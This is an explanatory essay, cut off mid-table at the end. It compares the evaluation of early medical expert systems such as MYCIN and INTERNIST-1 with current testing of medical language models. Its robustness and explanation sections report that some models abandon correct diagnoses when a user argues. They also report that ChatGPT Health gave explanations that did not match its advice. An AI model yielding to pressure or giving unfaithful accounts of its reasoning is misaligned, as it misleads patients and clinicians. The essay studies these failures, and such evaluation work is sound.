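# What the testing of early medical expert systems teaches about judging AI clinicians

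## The systems compared and the terms used to test them

A medical expert system is a computer program that gives advice about patients by applying a knowledge base, which people have written as rules or as weighted links between findings and diseases. Researchers built the best-known systems from the early 1970s on, and they put much effort into working out how to show that the advice was good. Doctors and the public now take medical questions to large language models (LLMs), which learn from very large amounts of text and answer in ordinary language. An LLM has no knowledge base that a person can print out and read, as the expert systems did, so judging one depends far more on testing its answers.

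### From MYCIN to chatbots

MYCIN, which a team at Stanford University began in 1972, recommended antibiotics but remained a research system. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter in the team's own book on the project, reports that the pharmacologist Stanley Cohen, the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe, then a medical student, first wanted a program that would monitor prescriptions and warn of bad antibiotic choices. They realised that such a program would need expertise in choosing antibiotics before it could criticise anyone's choice. A program that questioned a doctor at a terminal would also save them from having to link three separate computers. So they built one to advise physicians, first on bacteremia (bacteria in the blood) and later on meningitis (infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord).

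MYCIN took typed answers and returned a prescription. The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, from June 1978, shows a session about a real 34-year-old Stanford patient, though MYCIN played no part in the patient's treatment. The user worked through 43 numbered prompts on cultures, symptoms, spinal fluid, past surgery, allergies and weight. The user could reply that the answer was unknown, attach a number from 1 to 10 to show how certain it was, or type WHY to see the reason for a question. The program listed four bacteria that treatment should cover, then recommended ampicillin, 3.5 g every four hours, with gentamicin, 119 mg every eight hours, both calculated from a body weight of 70 kg. It warned against mixing the two drugs in one bottle and offered a second-best regimen on request.

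INTERNIST-1, built at the University of Pittsburgh from 1971, was designed to diagnose disease across all of general internal medicine, but not to recommend treatment. Randolph Miller, who joined the project as a second-year medical student under the eminent diagnostician Jack Myers and the computer scientist Harry Pople, recounts its history in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (2010). There was a practical reason to leave treatment out. Miller estimates that knowledge of the best therapies goes out of date within a few years, while the list of findings that an untreated disease produces changes over decades.

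INTERNIST-1 users had to describe each patient in a fixed vocabulary, which eventually held about 5,000 findings, such as "abdomen pain right upper quadrant". The vocabulary could mark a pain as acute or chronic, but it could not fully express the order in which symptoms had appeared, which is much of what distinguishes appendicitis from a longstanding bowel disease. Few working doctors would accept the program's demands, since a full case took 60 to 90 minutes and only people with an account on a computer facility at Stanford could run one directly. In the 1980s Miller and Myers moved the same knowledge base to personal computers as Quick Medical Reference (QMR), a set of tools that a clinician could consult in seconds or minutes. In an example Miller gives, the user enters four findings (fever, a particular heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell measure), and QMR returns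 135 ranked possibilities, with a bacterial infection of the heart lining at the top.

DXplain is the system from this generation that has lasted. Computer scientists at Massachusetts General Hospital developed it in 1984, according to *Traditional Diagnostic Decision Support Systems Outperform Generative AI for Diagnosing Disease*, a news release from the hospital's parent organisation, Mass General Brigham. Four decades later, the hospital's researchers were comparing it with LLMs. Like QMR, DXplain is a diagnostic decision support system, meaning that a clinician enters findings and receives a ranked list of diagnoses. It draws on thousands of disease profiles.

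People often apply the term "rule-based" loosely to all these programs. Newell's *Foreword* to the MYCIN book described MYCIN as a pure rule-based system, and the label fits, although MYCIN's rules also carried numerical weights. INTERNIST-1 used weighted links between findings and diseases. For each finding in a disease profile, one number expressed how strongly the finding suggested the disease and another how often the disease produced it. These two numbers roughly resemble probabilities. Other early programs used probabilities directly. In the early 1970s, the surgeon Tim de Dombal and colleagues in Leeds built one that applied Bayes' theorem to acute abdominal pain, using symptom frequencies from earlier patients.

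In the 2010s, companies and health services offered the public symptom checkers as websites and phone apps. The user picks symptoms from menus or answers multiple-choice questions, and gets a list of possible causes, advice on where to seek care, or both. A symptom checker relies on what users notice about their own bodies, whereas MYCIN and DXplain received findings from someone who had examined the patient and seen the laboratory results.

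LLMs take free text from both doctors and patients. A doctor can paste in a whole clinical note, and a patient can describe a pain in their own words. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced in July that users in the United States could also connect their medical records and the data from their phones and watches. In the conversation that follows, the LLM may list diagnoses, give a drug dose, advise calling an ambulance, or ask a question. This breadth makes testing harder. MYCIN's builders could test it on bacteremia and meningitis because it did nothing else, but whoever tests an LLM has to choose a few tasks from an open-ended range, and good results on those are weak evidence of how it will do on the rest.

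### How many people now ask

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, found that 34% had used a chatbot for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter of adults had used one to work out what was causing symptoms, 20% to understand lab results, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Regular use is less common. In a May poll, the health research organisation KFF (2026) found that 29% of US adults used AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024.

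By OpenAI's own count, more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT. They include people who want help with an exercise routine as well as people with chest pain. A smaller figure may matter more for judging risk. Gallup found that 14% of recent users had skipped a visit to a health care provider in the past 30 days because of what the AI told them, which it projected to about 14 million US adults. The survey cannot show how many of those visits were needed.

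The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed nearly 1,700 physicians, and its *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* reports that 81% used AI in their practices in 2026, up from 38% in 2023. Much of that use is paperwork and reading. O'Reilly (2026), *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, reports that 39% of physicians had AI summarise research and standards of care, 28% used it for billing codes, charts or visit notes, and 17% used it for help with diagnosis. The makers of OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, estimate that 40% of US doctors use it every day, which looks high beside those survey results. Researchers have tested medical programs most heavily on diagnosis since the 1970s, but it is a minority use of AI among doctors, though a common one among patients.

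### One patient, three programs

Suppose a 61-year-old woman develops a fever and a severe headache one evening. By morning she is drowsy and cannot bend her neck forward. A doctor at the hospital draws spinal fluid and finds many white cells and little sugar, but no visible bacteria.

The doctor would use MYCIN only after suspecting that the patient has an infection and sending off a culture. At a terminal, the doctor answers questions about whether she caught the infection in hospital, whether she has had neurosurgery, whether her kidneys work, and what she weighs. MYCIN then returns a list of likely bacteria and a set of drug doses. If an important fact about her fits none of the questions, the doctor cannot enter it.

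With DXplain, the doctor would enter fever, headache, stiff neck, drowsiness and the spinal fluid results as separate findings. The program would return a ranked list of possible diagnoses. Bacterial meningitis should be near the top, with viral meningitis and perhaps a bleed around the brain lower down. The doctor would have to decide on treatment without the program's help.

An LLM might receive the same case as a note pasted in by the same doctor. It might also receive it from the patient's husband, who types that his wife has a terrible headache and seems out of it, and asks whether this could be flu. He doesn't mention her neck because he doesn't know that it matters. To answer well, the LLM has to ask about her neck or tell him to get her to hospital regardless.

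So the three programs work from different information about the patient. By the time MYCIN or DXplain is used, a trained person has already picked out the relevant facts. If a researcher gives an LLM a tidy paragraph that includes the stiff neck, the result is evidence about how well the LLM works for the doctor, but only weak evidence about how well it works for the husband.

### The vocabulary of testing

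That paragraph is a case vignette, a written summary of a real or invented patient used as a test item. The differential diagnosis is the list of conditions that could explain her symptoms. Triage means deciding how urgently and where someone should be seen. Telling the husband that his wife can wait for an appointment next week would be under-triage, advice to seek less urgent care than she needs.

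To score any of this, a tester needs a reference standard, which is the answer the program's answer is compared with. *The Problem of Evaluation*, another chapter in the MYCIN team's book, uses the older term "gold standard" and gives the example of judging a new blood test for liver disease against liver biopsies from the same patients. For the woman's diagnosis, the standard could be a culture that grows bacteria from her spinal fluid. Her treatment has no such standard, because she needs drugs before the culture is ready and several regimens may be defensible. The MYCIN team decided that neither the bacteria eventually found nor the patient's recovery was a suitable standard for advice given under that uncertainty, so they used the opinions of recognised experts. This choice is reasonable, but it makes the standard uncertain wherever the experts disagree. The chapter acknowledges that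 the problem is general, since people tend to build expert systems for fields where decisions rest on judgment. Triage advice has the same problem, and testers usually fall back on a panel of clinicians.

Blinding means hiding from the judges which answers came from a machine and which from people. The MYCIN team learned that they needed it after running their first formal study without it. The experts knew they were judging a computer, and the team saw signs that they were applying different, perhaps stricter, criteria than they would have applied to a colleague. Bias could just as easily run the other way if a fluent machine impresses the judges.

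A held-out case is one that played no part in building or tuning the system. The early projects show why keeping such cases separate takes discipline. By 1973 the MYCIN team had run perhaps a hundred bacteremia cases through the program, changing the knowledge base whenever something went wrong, and its members saw that anecdotes of good results on such cases would not persuade anyone. In Pittsburgh, Miller recalls, Myers tried each new disease profile on an artificial textbook case and then on harder real ones, about 2,000 cases over two decades. When the program missed a confirmed diagnosis, he looked for a gap in the knowledge base and filled it only if the published literature supported the change. That rule kept him from changing the knowledge base just to fit the tests. Even so, once a case has prompted a correction, it can no longer show how the program performs on a new patient, though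 it can still show whether a later change has broken something. The team re-ran its textbook cases every two or three years for that purpose. With an LLM, the separation is harder to guarantee because its training text may contain the test cases or their answers, a problem called contamination.

### Four questions a test can answer

Studies of medical programs often get lumped together as showing that a program "works". They address at least four different questions:

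1. Is the advice right?
2. Is it as good as a doctor's?
3. Does it help the person who uses the program?
4. Do patients do better?

A score against a reference standard measures only whether the advice is right. To judge whether 70% correct is impressive, someone has to test doctors on the same cases. Almost any doctor would diagnose our patient with meningitis once the spinal fluid results were back, so the same diagnosis from a program is weak evidence of skill. On cases of a very obscure disease, 70% might be better than any specialist in the hospital would score.

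A program that matches doctors on paper may still not help anyone. The correct diagnosis may be in a list of 135 that nobody reads to the end, or a doctor may see it and overrule it. The husband may leave out the symptom that the diagnosis depends on. But even a badly ranked list may help by reminding a tired doctor of a disease they had forgotten. Users' satisfaction is weak evidence that a program helps. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 95% of people who use chatbots for health call the information at least somewhat helpful, but someone who had been falsely reassured would probably say the same, at least for a while.

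A program can help its user without changing what happens to the patient. If the doctor started antibiotics when the woman arrived, a faster or more confident diagnosis may make no difference to her recovery. To find out whether a program affects patients, researchers have to compare those whose care involved it with similar patients whose care did not, and they need a large number of patients when the harm they are studying is rare.

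The MYCIN team's chapter *The Problem of Evaluation* sets out nine steps from first design to general release, with separate studies of the quality of the program's decisions, its acceptability to users, and its usefulness on a large scale. When the chapter appeared, only a few expert systems had had their decisions tested in a structured way, and essentially none had been formally assessed with their intended users. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) make the same separation in *Medical world models in healthcare*, a review of AI models that simulate how a patient's condition changes over time. They warn against confusing technical capability with clinical effectiveness, and find that most studies in their field are retrospective, narrow or preclinical.

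One part of the MYCIN scheme applies poorly to chatbots. According to the chapter, if a program's decisions have passed testing and users then reject it, the fault must lie in human factors such as its wording or the terminal. That is plausible when a doctor answers fixed questions, because the program receives much the same facts in the study as on the ward. With a chatbot, the user decides what to mention, so the advice itself can be worse at home than in the test.

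## Inspecting what a program knows and where its knowledge ends

Testers could start checking an expert system before they had a patient to try it on. People had written down its knowledge, so a doctor could read a rule and object to it, and a programmer could count the diseases it covered, or change a number and run the program again. An LLM stores what it has learned in billions of numerical weights that nobody can read as medical knowledge.

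### One MYCIN rule and its arithmetic

MYCIN used about 450 rules and 1,000 further facts stored in tables, according to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of the team's book. Under MYCIN's rule 36, if an organism grown in a laboratory from a patient's sample is gram-negative (it does not keep the purple dye of a standard stain), rod-shaped and anaerobic, there is suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.6, that it is *Bacteroides*. A microbiologist can judge that rule without knowing about computers.

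The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 and +1 for how strongly the evidence supports or opposes a conclusion. *Details of the Consultation System*, another chapter of the book, prints a similar rule with a factor of 0.8, which MYCIN rendered in English as "strongly suggestive". If the user was unsure of a fact, the program multiplied the certainty of the rule's least certain condition by the rule's own factor. If the user was 0.7 certain that the organism was anaerobic and the other conditions were certain, rule 36 would contribute 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.

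Often more than one rule supported the same conclusion. MYCIN combined two positive certainty factors, x and y, with the formula x + y(1 − x), so factors of 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76. The second rule adds 40% of the remaining distance to certainty, which is 1, and the order of the rules does not affect the result. MYCIN treated anything with a factor of 0.2 or less as unknown, which spared the user many questions about remote possibilities.

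Because the team could inspect the formula, they could trace some wrong conclusions to the arithmetic. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* gives an example from the early version, which totalled the evidence for and against a hypothesis and subtracted one total from the other. Eight or nine supporting rules could bring a hypothesis to 0.999. A single opposing rule of 0.8 then reduced it to 0.199, just under the cut-off, so the program dropped a hypothesis that nearly all the evidence favoured. From about 1977 the program divided the difference by one minus the smaller total, so the same evidence gave 0.199 ÷ 0.2, or about 0.99.

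Other weaknesses remained. Many weak clues could add up to near-certainty, since ten rules of 0.2 each combine to 0.89. The team knew this and judged that it did little harm in infectious disease, where few rules bore on any one conclusion. A certainty factor also mixed how likely an organism was with how bad it would be to miss it. The rules gave *Pseudomonas* extra weight in burned patients, for instance, because it often kills and resists most common antibiotics. A factor of 0.6 was therefore not a probability, and nobody could check it by counting how often the conclusion turned out true. Heckerman and Shortliffe, in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, later argued that belief networks, which are based on probability theory, overcome many of these limits.

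People could also learn only so much by reading the rules. The team declined to publish them as a guide for doctors because they left out many of the causes that connect a finding to a conclusion and did not make the overall strategy of diagnosis explicit. A reader could check one rule fairly easily but would have difficulty checking the whole set.

### Scoring a disease in INTERNIST-1

Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1*, printed the program's entire profile of alcoholic hepatitis, a liver inflammation caused by drinking. The two numbers attached to each finding are its evoking strength (how strongly it suggests the disease) and its frequency (how often the disease produces it). A third number, the import, belongs to the finding itself and measures how badly it needs an explanation in any patient. The program converted all three into points:

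| Level | Finding present and explained (evoking strength) | Expected finding absent (frequency) | Finding present but unexplained (import) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | – | – |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

In an invented patient, alcoholic hepatitis gains 35 points from four findings: recent drinking (evoking strength 2, 10 points), jaundice (strength 1, 4 points), fever (strength 0, 1 point) and a liver biopsy showing Mallory bodies, which are clumps of protein in damaged cells (strength 3, 20 points). It loses 30 points because the biopsy lacks the small patches of dead and inflamed tissue that essentially all patients with the disease have (frequency 5). It loses another 40 because the patient has a finding of import 5 that alcoholic hepatitis cannot explain, which leaves a score of −35.

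This negative total would not rule out alcoholic hepatitis. INTERNIST-1 compared the leading disease only with its competitors, meaning other diseases that account for much the same findings. It diagnosed the leading disease if that disease was at least 90 points ahead of its nearest competitor, or had none. Alcoholic hepatitis at −35 would therefore be diagnosed if its nearest competitor scored −125. Miller and colleagues chose 90 because it is slightly more than the 80 points given for a finding that proves a disease by itself. With a smaller lead, the program asked further questions. If it had no questions left, it listed the candidates and reported that it could not decide between them.

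A doctor can follow all this on paper and find fault with it, as INTERNIST-1's builders did. Patients with too much of one form of the pigment bilirubin in the blood usually have it in the urine as well, but the program gave points for each finding separately. It therefore counted nearly the same evidence twice and scored the most common explanation too highly.

### Checks that needed no new patients

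The simplest check was to count the diseases a program included. In 1982, INTERNIST-1 had over 500 disease profiles, which had taken 15 person-years of work, and its builders estimated its coverage at 70 to 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. The chance that a program covers all of a patient's diagnoses falls quickly as the number of diagnoses grows. If a patient has three major diagnoses, and the program includes each with a probability of 0.75, the chance that it includes all three is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42%.

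Coverage is useful mainly for predicting failure. A program will miss any disease it has no profile for, but an existing profile may still contain a wrong weight or lack an important finding. Coverage figures also depend on what the builders count as included. MYCIN listed 120 organisms, but its rules linked only 25 of them directly to evidence. It could identify the others only through tables or the results of earlier cultures.

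A second check was to vary the certainty factors and see whether the advice changed. In emails from February 1976, William Clancey, then a student on the MYCIN project, maintained that changes of 0.2 either way made no difference as long as the factors stayed above the cut-off. Victor Yu, who was writing the meningitis rules, replied that this was certainly untrue of his rules. Yu had given many small clues factors as low as 0.05 and relied on them to add up past the 0.2 cut-off.

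In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper ran the experiment on ten meningitis cases. They rounded every certainty factor in the program to a coarser scale and reran the cases. For example, on a scale with five intervals, every factor became 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.

| Intervals on the scale | Cases with a different list of organisms (of 10) | Cases with a different treatment (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
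| 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 |

So the treatment hardly depended on the exact numbers, even when the only values left were 0, 0.5 and 1. This was reassuring, because the experts had largely guessed the numbers. But the treatment stayed the same partly because one antibiotic kills many kinds of bacteria, so the program could identify a different organism and still prescribe the same drug. The experiment also used only ten cases, and it didn't test what happens when a rule is missing or wrong. *The Problem of Evaluation* drew the modest conclusion that the exact numbers mattered less than the content of the rules.

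The same chapter recommends a check for programs that people keep correcting. A new rule can interact with old ones and spoil the advice on cases the program used to handle well, so the team kept a library of old cases on the computer and ran them all through each revised version. This method suits rules particularly well because the same facts always produce the same answer. A changed answer must therefore come from the changed rule, which someone can then inspect.

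### Who noticed the patient outside the field

The builders knew roughly where each program's knowledge ended, but the programs mostly did not detect when a case fell outside it. Miller and colleagues acknowledged that INTERNIST-1 could not reach a diagnosis missing from its knowledge base, and they excluded such cases from their trial after reading the pathologists' final diagnoses. A doctor with a living patient can't exclude cases this way, because the final diagnosis is not yet known.

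Because of its scoring method, INTERNIST-1 would handle badly any disease missing from its knowledge base. It would score only the diseases it covered. Each would lose points for findings it could not explain, but only the gap between competing diseases counted, so the program would not flag a very low best score. It might well diagnose the wrong disease that came closest to fitting the findings. Or it might fail to decide, which the doctor could easily mistake for a hard choice among the diseases on the screen.

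MYCIN had one crude way to signal ignorance. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert System Need Common Sense*, reported that it answered "unrecognized response" to the name of any bacterium it lacked, such as the cause of Legionnaires' disease, which scientists understood only after the program was finished. This did not help when a familiar word appeared in an unfamiliar situation. When told that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die from the untreated diarrhoea long before the course was over. McCarthy also told MYCIN that a sample of amniotic fluid came from a man, and it accepted this.

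McCarthy called such programs "brittle" because they are hard to extend past the scope their designers intended and usually fail to recognise their own limits. An infectious disease specialist asked about an unfamiliar problem will normally hesitate or call a colleague. MYCIN applied its rules with the same certainty factors whether or not a case fell within its scope, because nothing in the rules represented that scope. It represented bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection and drugs but, as McCarthy pointed out, not illness or death. If the stiff neck of the 61-year-old woman in the earlier example had come from a bleed around the brain, MYCIN would have had no way to represent that possibility.

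McCarthy allowed that this might be tolerable, since a physician would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea and would look elsewhere for how to do it. That is a fair defence of MYCIN, which only doctors were meant to use, but it makes the user responsible for noticing where the program's knowledge ends, which the woman's husband, typing to a chatbot, could not do.

### Taking the right answer away

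An LLM would very probably mention fluids for cholera. Its training data covers nearly every disease, so a list of the missing ones would be short, and nobody could compile it. It is more useful to test whether an LLM refrains from answering when it lacks a good answer. The most common way to do this is to remove the correct option from an exam question.

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) sampled 100 questions from MedQA, a question set based on medical licensing exams, and replaced the right option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the correct answer for 68 of them. All six models tested were less accurate on the changed versions of those 68 questions than on the originals. The only two models built to reason at length before answering had the smallest drops, DeepSeek-R1 from 93% to 84% and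 o3-mini from 96% to 79%. GPT-4o fell from 85% to 49% and Llama 3.3 70B from 81% to 43%.

Bedi and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the models match familiar patterns instead of reasoning. That is plausible, but the models may also have learned that "none of the above" is seldom the right answer on an exam, which is more a test-taking habit than a gap in medical knowledge. The study didn't test doctors, so it can't show how much of the drop is specific to the models.

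All six models are now old, but the weakness persists in newer ones. In *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (October 2026), the same kind of replacement lowered accuracy in 21 of 23 model configurations. The strongest model overall fell from 82% to 67%. Even on questions it had originally answered correctly, it recognised that the correct answer was missing only 70% of the time.

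Whether a model rejects wrong answers also depends on how the option to decline is worded, which is harder to explain as a gap in knowledge. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 LLMs on three sets of questions, including difficult real cases from a medical journal, and replaced the right answer with one of three phrases. On the journal cases, where the other three options were all wrong, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" about half the time, "I don't know" 25% of the time and "I need assistance" 20% of the time. Random guessing among the four options would give 25%. In several model families, larger versions improved more at finding the right answer than at rejecting wrong ones, which widened the gap between the two abilities.

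INTERNIST-1 also had a threshold for declining to answer, but it was a number, 90, that anyone could read and argue should be higher. GPT-5.2 declined half as often after a change in wording that made no medical difference. These results come from multiple-choice tests, though. In a real conversation, an LLM can ask a question or recommend a doctor without choosing from a list, so it may be more or less cautious than it looks here.

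### Taking the facts away

A doctor may also be unable to answer because the patient's history is incomplete. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) had one LLM find and delete the details needed to answer each question, then gave the incomplete question to other models. They tested four versions of each question: complete or incomplete, with or without an option to abstain.

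They also measured how unsure each model was, using a method called conformal prediction. Each model gave every option a probability. The researchers used 30% of the questions to find a cut-off that the correct option cleared at least nine times in ten, then counted how many options cleared it on each remaining question. If only one did, the model was confident, and if four did, it was close to guessing.

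Removing essential facts made the models only slightly less sure, though one would expect a large effect. Adding an option to abstain raised both uncertainty and abstention far more. Part of the rise in uncertainty may be mechanical, since an extra option is one more candidate that can clear the cut-off. The LLM that deleted the facts may also sometimes have left enough information to answer from. Even so, the result suggests that the models responded more to having the option to abstain than to missing essential facts.

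Machcha and colleagues recommend offering models an "I don't know" option, but Guo and colleagues found that including one led models to pick wrong answers more often. In *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, a model called Jev abstained on about 4.5% of questions when allowed to, and its accuracy on the rest rose by half a percentage point at most. Another model gained four points, but only by withholding nearly a quarter of its decisions. On these figures, the option is easy to add but a weak safeguard.

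### Changing the words, then the patient

Clancey and Cooper varied the numbers inside MYCIN, whereas testers of an LLM vary its input. If they reword a question without changing its meaning, the answer should stay the same. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) measured how rewording affected several small models on three sets of health questions. The more harmful of two kinds of rewording lowered Mistral-7B's average accuracy from 58% to 45%, but lowered Llama 3.1-8B's only from 70% to 67%.

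Accuracy alone doesn't show how often a model changes its answers. Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano each changed about 19.5% of their answers, but Qwen2.5-7B lost six points of accuracy and GPT-4.1-Nano lost eight, because Qwen2.5-7B more often swapped one wrong answer for another. A patient who asks twice and gets two different answers has reason to worry even if the model's average score is steady. Larger models may well do better, and we can infer little from these figures about the models most people now use.

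The opposite test changes a clinical detail that should change the answer. *MamaBench* (2026) does this with cases of mothers and children. GPT-4o diagnosed 77% of the original cases correctly but only 47% when it also had to handle the altered details, so changing the details made it fail in about two in five of the cases it had first got right. GLM-5 fell from 55% to 27%. If an answer stays the same when details change, the program may be robust or may not be using the information. MYCIN's stable prescriptions were ambiguous in this way too, though less so.

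Some testers instead check whether a model keeps a correct answer under pressure. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) took diagnoses that a model had right at first and challenged them over several turns. GPT-4o and Claude were the best at the initial diagnosis but abandoned correct diagnoses much more than Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 did. Ranking the models by their first answers alone would therefore put them in the wrong order for a patient who argues.

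### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

When a MYCIN user typed WHY, the program displayed the rule that had prompted its question. The explanation could be opaque and gave no deeper justification for the rule, but it accurately described what the program was doing. An LLM explains itself by writing more text, which may be medically sound but have little to do with how the model arrived at its advice. Auditors of ChatGPT Health have reported explanations that did not match the advice beside them.

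One way to check what evidence a program uses is to remove a finding and see whether the diagnosis changes. If an LLM names a stiff neck as decisive, deleting it should affect the diagnosis. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) applies this idea to simulated patients, and much of the work consists of ruling out false alarms. Deleting a finding can make a case description unusual, which could itself affect the model's answer, so the researchers also neutralised findings in 200 cases and compared the results. In another 100 cases, they varied the instructions and the order of the options. Most of the suspicious patterns their automatic search found were too loose to count as failures, but a smaller group persisted through these changes.

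This identifies which findings influence the answer, but a tester would still have to compare them with the findings the model cites. There is other evidence that asking a model for its reasoning changes its advice, rather than only producing a report of a decision already made. When Guo and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to set out its steps before answering, its accuracy fell by 10 to 13 percentage points on their three sets of questions.

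### When the vendor changes the model

A company can replace the model behind a medical chatbot overnight. To check for changes, a hospital can follow the MYCIN team's example and keep a library of old cases with the model's earlier answers, then run the same cases again after each update. This takes more work than it did with rules because an LLM may answer the same question differently on two occasions. The hospital therefore needs several runs before and after the update to tell a real change from noise. It should also count how many individual answers changed, because two versions with equal averages can make different mistakes. It should test abstention separately, since Guo and colleagues found that it lagged behind accuracy as models grew. If something has got worse, the hospital has no rule it can inspect and correct.

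Developers have published little of this kind for medical LLMs. Al-Dajani, Duchicela and colleagues (2025), in *Expertise Is What We Want*, mention that they moved from GPT-4 Turbo to OpenAI's later o1 model while building a cancer program, and that experts had less and less to correct. This impression, formed during development, is weaker evidence than a rerun of fixed cases.

### Joining an LLM to written rules

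The cancer program is more interesting for its design, which brings back a knowledge base. Color Health, a US company, built it to work out which tests a newly diagnosed cancer patient still needs before treatment. An LLM first translates published guidelines into formal logic, and experts review the result. For each patient, an LLM then reads the medical record, answers yes, no or unknown to a list of questions, such as whether the lymph nodes contain cancer, and cites the sentences it relied on. Ordinary software applies the rules to those answers. The rules are readable and have version numbers, so a hospital can tell which ones were in use on a given day. An expert can also change one rule without retraining anything.

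Al-Dajani and colleagues tried it on the records of 50 patients with breast cancer and 50 with colon cancer, from the University of California, San Francisco. They processed each patient's records twice, once up to diagnosis and once up to treatment. A primary care physician reviewed the output and changed 260 of 12,532 answers about the records (2.1%) and 135 of 2,971 recommended tests (4.5%). The median time per patient was under seven and a half minutes.

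Those percentages make the program look somewhat better than it was. The 135 changes across 200 runs amount to about two for every three plans. The physician worked for the company and saw the program's answer before giving a verdict, which makes agreement easier. An independent doctor working only from the records would have been a stricter test.

The corrections show which parts of the program a tester can check by inspection and which still need test cases. Many came from the LLM's reading of the record. It recorded a 56-year-old patient as over 65, and another as postmenopausal only because she was over 50, where the physician thought the answer should be "unknown". A tester could never have found either mistake by reading the rules. Other corrections came from applying a rule too literally. The program recommended a whole-body scan for a patient with breast cancer because it counted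 kidney failure and an enlarged heart as signs that the cancer had reached other organs. The physician removed the recommendation because the cancer had caused neither. Miller and colleagues had described the same fault four decades earlier, when they wrote that INTERNIST-1's greatest failing was that it did not attribute findings to their proper causes.

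## Tests on published hard cases

Reading a program's knowledge base shows what it has to reason from, but to learn whether it reaches the right diagnosis, testers need patients whose diagnoses they already know. For half a century, many testers have taken these cases from the clinicopathological conferences (CPCs) that the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) has printed since 1923. In a CPC at Massachusetts General Hospital, an invited doctor, called the discussant, receives a patient's history, examination and test results. The discussant works through the possible diagnoses in front of colleagues and chooses one, and then a pathologist reveals what the tissue showed. Each CPC gives testers a detailed case with a firm answer, along with a doctor's diagnosis to compare with the program's.

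### INTERNIST-1 and the cases of 1969

Many of the cases that Miller and colleagues had used to improve INTERNIST-1 were CPCs, so for the formal trial they chose 1969, a year from which they had never given the program an NEJM case. Project members read the final diagnoses of 42 cases from that year and rejected the 23 with a major diagnosis that the knowledge base lacked, which left 19. For those, they entered only the findings printed before the pathologist's report, which were the ones the discussant had seen, and they did not change the knowledge base until the trial was over.

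The 19 patients had 43 major diagnoses, meaning those central to the patient's problem. INTERNIST-1 got credit for a definitive diagnosis if it concluded that the disease was the correct one, and for a tentative diagnosis if it reached no conclusion but ranked the correct disease first. A correct disease ranked second counted as a miss. The team scored the hospital's clinicians and the discussants in the same way, from the published record.

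| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital clinicians | Case discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, definitive | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct, tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| All correct (of 43) | 25 (58%) | 28 (65%) | 35 (81%) |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong diagnoses named | 11 | 13 | 13 |

The program was clearly worse than the discussants. It also got three fewer diagnoses right than the clinicians, but with only 43 diagnoses, a gap that small could easily be chance. The program compares better in the bottom row, which shows the share of named diagnoses that were right. INTERNIST-1 named 36 diagnoses and got 25 right, or 69%, compared with 68% for the clinicians and 73% for the discussants. So a diagnosis from the program was about as trustworthy as one from a doctor, and its main weakness was leaving diseases out. Many of the diseases it missed were hard for people too, since the clinicians, the discussant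 or both also missed 11 of those 18.

Miller and colleagues then sorted the program's errors into faults in the knowledge base and faults in the reasoning. The most common error, with six instances, was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. One patient had low blood potassium and a brain disturbance caused by liver failure. Low potassium can contribute to that disturbance, but the disease profile did not separate causes from effects. Once INTERNIST-1 had concluded the diagnosis, it treated the low potassium as explained and did not search for its cause. In another case, it could not determine whether a mass in the pancreas or one in the liver was pressing on the stomach, and it diagnosed a liver tumour in a patient with pancreatitis. Two more failures came from failing to recognise severity.

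This list was arguably more useful than the score, because the builders could see from it what to change. They planned to reorganise the knowledge base around the bodily processes that link a disease to its findings.

INTERNIST-1's evaluators concluded that it was not reliable enough for clinical use. They had tested it on cases from clinicopathological conferences (CPCs) because these were difficult and detailed enough to expose its strengths and weaknesses. But they warned against using CPCs to validate a program for the clinic, even one that did well on them. For clinical validation, they wanted a prospective trial comparing the program with clinicians on accuracy, cost and danger to the patient.

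### What the exclusions do to the score

Miller and colleagues had good reason to reject the 23 patients. They wanted to test the program's reasoning, and these cases would mostly have tested how much the builders had written down so far, which they already knew. They published the rule and the number of cases it removed, and reported that the missing diagnoses were neither rarer nor more complex than the others. The number is also believable, since 19 of the 42 patients remained, or 45%, close to the 42% they expected for patients with three major diagnoses.

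But a doctor using the program in 1969 would have met all 42 patients. INTERNIST-1 was certain to miss at least one major diagnosis in 23 of them, and the doctor would have had no warning. We can estimate the effect on the score by assuming that the rejected patients had about 2.3 major diagnoses each, like the accepted ones, which gives a total of about 95 for all 42 patients.

| What counts | Correct | Score |
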